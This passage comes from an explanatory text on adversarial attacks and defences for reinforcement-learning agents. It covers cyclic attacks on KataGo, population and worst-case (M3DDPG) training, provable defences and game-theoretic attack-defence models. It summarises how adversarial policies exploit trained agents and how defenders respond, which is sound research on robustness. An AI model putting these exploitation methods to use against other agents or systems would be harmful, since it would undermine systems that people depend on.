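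The transformer's losses show that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The losses are weaker evidence of how little computation an attacker would need to exploit a fully trained transformer, because this one had received only a small fraction of KataGo's training and its own adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues also mention a separate project in which a hybrid of the two designs was more robust but still misjudged some rings.

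Amateurs could defend against all of these attacks almost every time, so in these positions they were safer than any of the programs. People can also carry out several of the attacks. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo, which was playing without search.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024. No published test seems to cover a later one, so it isn't known whether the cyclic attack still works in late 2026. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the original attack as a leading example of the problem.

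Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, since any fixed attack was easy to defend against. That would require a faster way to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations where an agent fails, without training an adversary.

### Training against a varied population

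Another approach is to make the agent's training opponents more varied from the start. Czempin and Gleave trained an agent against $n$ opponents, each starting from different random weights. They alternated between training the opponents against the fixed agent and training the agent against all the fixed opponents. Every opponent trained for as long as the agent did, so the process required $n+1$ times as much training as the agent alone.

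They tested this in two small zero-sum games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a light beam. An adversary could beat agents trained by ordinary self-play after less than 60% as much training as those agents had received. It needed almost twice as much training to beat agents trained with 80 opponents. The defense therefore took 81 times as much training to roughly double the amount the attacker needed.

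Even that gain depended on when the attacker stopped training. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while those trained against self-play agents got worse after a while. The researchers suspect that training against self-play agents is less stable. Some self-play agents also happened to be hard to exploit.

Population training worked better in Simple Push, a game in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender. Against an aggressor trained by self-play, an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice as much reward as an ordinary defender. An aggressor trained against a population of opponents did about as well under attack as the self-play aggressor had done against its normal opponent. Two opponents were enough, though this took three times as much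 computation as training the agent alone, and using up to 16 brought no clear benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a few.

The attack failed in the original version of Simple Push and worked only after a cheap-talk channel was added. The players were opponents, so the best policy was to ignore the messages. Attacks succeeded when there were 50 or more possible messages and failed when there were fewer than 25. The comparison of humanoid and four-legged sumo robots also suggests that an agent becomes more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its input, but this result is better evidence because the players' bodies stayed the same.

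Other methods choose the opponents more carefully. One repeatedly trains a new policy to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones and adds it to the population. Others aim directly for an equilibrium, and have beaten professionals at poker and scaled to Stratego, a board game whose game tree is far larger than Go's. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both consider these methods promising, but neither group tested them against its attacks.

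### Training for the worst case

An agent can also train as if everyone else were about to do whatever harms it most. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built this assumption into a method called M3DDPG. Agent $i$ learns a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a_j,\; j \neq i} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)\Big],$$

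where $a_i$ is the action its own policy chooses. $Q_i$ estimates its total reward if the agents take these actions now and the others continue to act in the worst way for it.

Finding the true minimum at every training step would take too long when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint. M3DDPG instead shifts each of the other agents' actions slightly in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest:

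$$\hat\epsilon_j = -\alpha\, \nabla_{a_j} Q_i .$$

This method resembles the gradient methods for editing a camera image, but it changes other agents' actions and is used for defense. It requires only one extra gradient calculation. If $\alpha$ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the agents may not learn a good policy.

The researchers tested M3DDPG in four games, including one where two teammates must reach a landmark without revealing to an opponent which one it is. They froze the trained agents, then trained a new adversary from scratch to minimise the agents' reward. In all four games, agents trained with M3DDPG kept more of their reward than agents trained without it.

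The researchers acknowledge that the small steps are also the method's main weakness. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if its opponent stays put, slightly less if the opponent moves a little to the right, and −100 if the opponent moves five units to the left. The gradient points to the right, so the agent prepares for a reward of perhaps 9.9 and never for −100. Such training could easily miss an attack like the ring in Go, which takes a long series of unusual moves.

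### Guarantees against small edits

Some defences come with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. For example, for the linear policy in the section on edited inputs, no edit smaller than 0.1 per input can raise the probability of the chosen action to 50%. This guarantee does not cover large changes to a few inputs, which an agent can cause by moving in view of the victim.

Peng and colleagues tested existing defences against their hostile bystanders. One designed for manipulated inputs had no effect. PATROL worked only in zero-sum games with one victim and one adversary, and only when the defender already knew about the attacker's agent. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes a provable defence designed for adversarial policies.

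### Treating attack and defence as one game

A defence that works against known attacks may fail as soon as the attacker changes its method. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the policy that does best when the attacker responds to it as well as possible. In the notation of the first section, the target chooses

$$\pi_2^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_2}\; \min_{\pi_1 \in BR(\pi_2)} J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

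where $J_2$ is what the target can expect to earn and $BR(\pi_2)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses to $\pi_2$. The minimum covers the case where several attacks suit the attacker equally well but some hurt the target more.

The attacker in this model can change the state of the environment or the target's observation, action or reward, within set limits. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is again a one-agent problem. McMahan and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. Solving it would still take far too long for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states.

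Finding the best defence is much harder if the attacker can change observations, because the target then has to work out the true state from a history of observations that may be false. Such attacks are relatively easy to plan, but in the worst case even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to find.

If the attacker cannot alter observations and the target can see the full state, the target can find its best defence by working backwards from the last time step. Suppose a purely hostile attacker can replace the target's action $a$ with any action $a'$ from a set $B(s,a)$. The value of state $s$ at time $t$ is then

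$$V_t(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{a' \in B(s,a)} \Big( R_2(s,a') + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big] \Big).$$

For each possible action, the target works out the most harmful replacement, and then picks the action whose worst result is best.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate the approach on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 each time it enters a square of lava. The shortest path takes 18 moves, so it can earn at most 3. An attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored areas near the other corners. When the agent followed its original path through one of these areas, false observations reduced its total to −100 and altered actions reduced it to −160. Under the defensive policy, the agent went between the two areas and still earned 3.

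This defence did not reduce the agent's reward because the safe path was just as short. If the safe path had taken 20 moves, the agent would have earned a reward of only 1, even with no attacker present. The agent also had to know where the attacker could interfere. McMahan and colleagues add that even an optimal defence may be useless against a very powerful attacker, so defenders also need better ways to detect and restrict attacks.

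### What safety costs

As the coin-tossing guard showed, equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game is safe but passes up chances to win more. A guard can also compromise by following an intruder's lean only some of the time. The table shows the share of intruders the guard would stop. Deceptive intruders run the opposite way from how they lean.

| How often the guard follows the lean | Honest intruders stopped | Deceptive intruders stopped | Stopped if 5% are deceptive |
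|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

For each point the guard gains against honest intruders, it loses a point against deceptive ones. Always following the lean is the best policy if only 5% of intruders are deceptive and that share never changes, but it becomes the worst if intruders can learn.

An agent that cooperates with others also loses by ignoring them, as the guard would if it ignored a colleague's lean. If the guard can't tell colleagues from deceptive intruders, and letting an intruder through is as bad as failing to cooperate with a colleague, it should follow leans whenever more than half come from colleagues. If letting an intruder through is ten times as bad, it should follow them only when more than 91% do.

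Playing an equilibrium does not guarantee safety here either. The guard and its colleague succeed if they go through different doorways, so "guard left, colleague right" and "guard right, colleague left" are both equilibria. If the guard follows the first and the colleague follows the second, both go left and collide every time.

Even the best policy may be exploitable. The driver in the first section, for example, brakes for a car that cuts in. If the driver loses 1 point by braking and 1,000 in a collision, braking is the better choice whenever there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other car won't give way. Czempin and Gleave therefore expect agents trained in games where both sides can gain to be easier to exploit than agents trained in zero-sum games.

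Adversarially Robust Control, a method for self-driving cars, trains a driving policy against several hostile vehicles at once and penalises it for departing too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the policy might learn to avoid hostile drivers but drive badly among ordinary ones.

Adversarial training can also fail when agents share a goal. If two agents have to carry a table together, an adversary rewarded for making the pair fail can refuse to lift its end. Its partner then learns nothing useful, because no policy would succeed. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). They prevent it by requiring every agent's policy to be the best response to some possible partner, and they use opponent shaping to find such policies. An adversary could then lift the table in an unexpected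 way if that were the best response to some partner, but it could not refuse to lift its end.

An agent that can tell its partners from its opponents can be more cautious with opponents. A guard that recognises its colleagues can follow their leans and choose at random when facing anyone else. An adversary would then have to pass for a colleague before its lean had any effect. Tracking where a message came from and checking for signs of deception, as in the previous two sections, can therefore make an agent safer without losing the useful signals from partners that it would miss by ignoring all signals.
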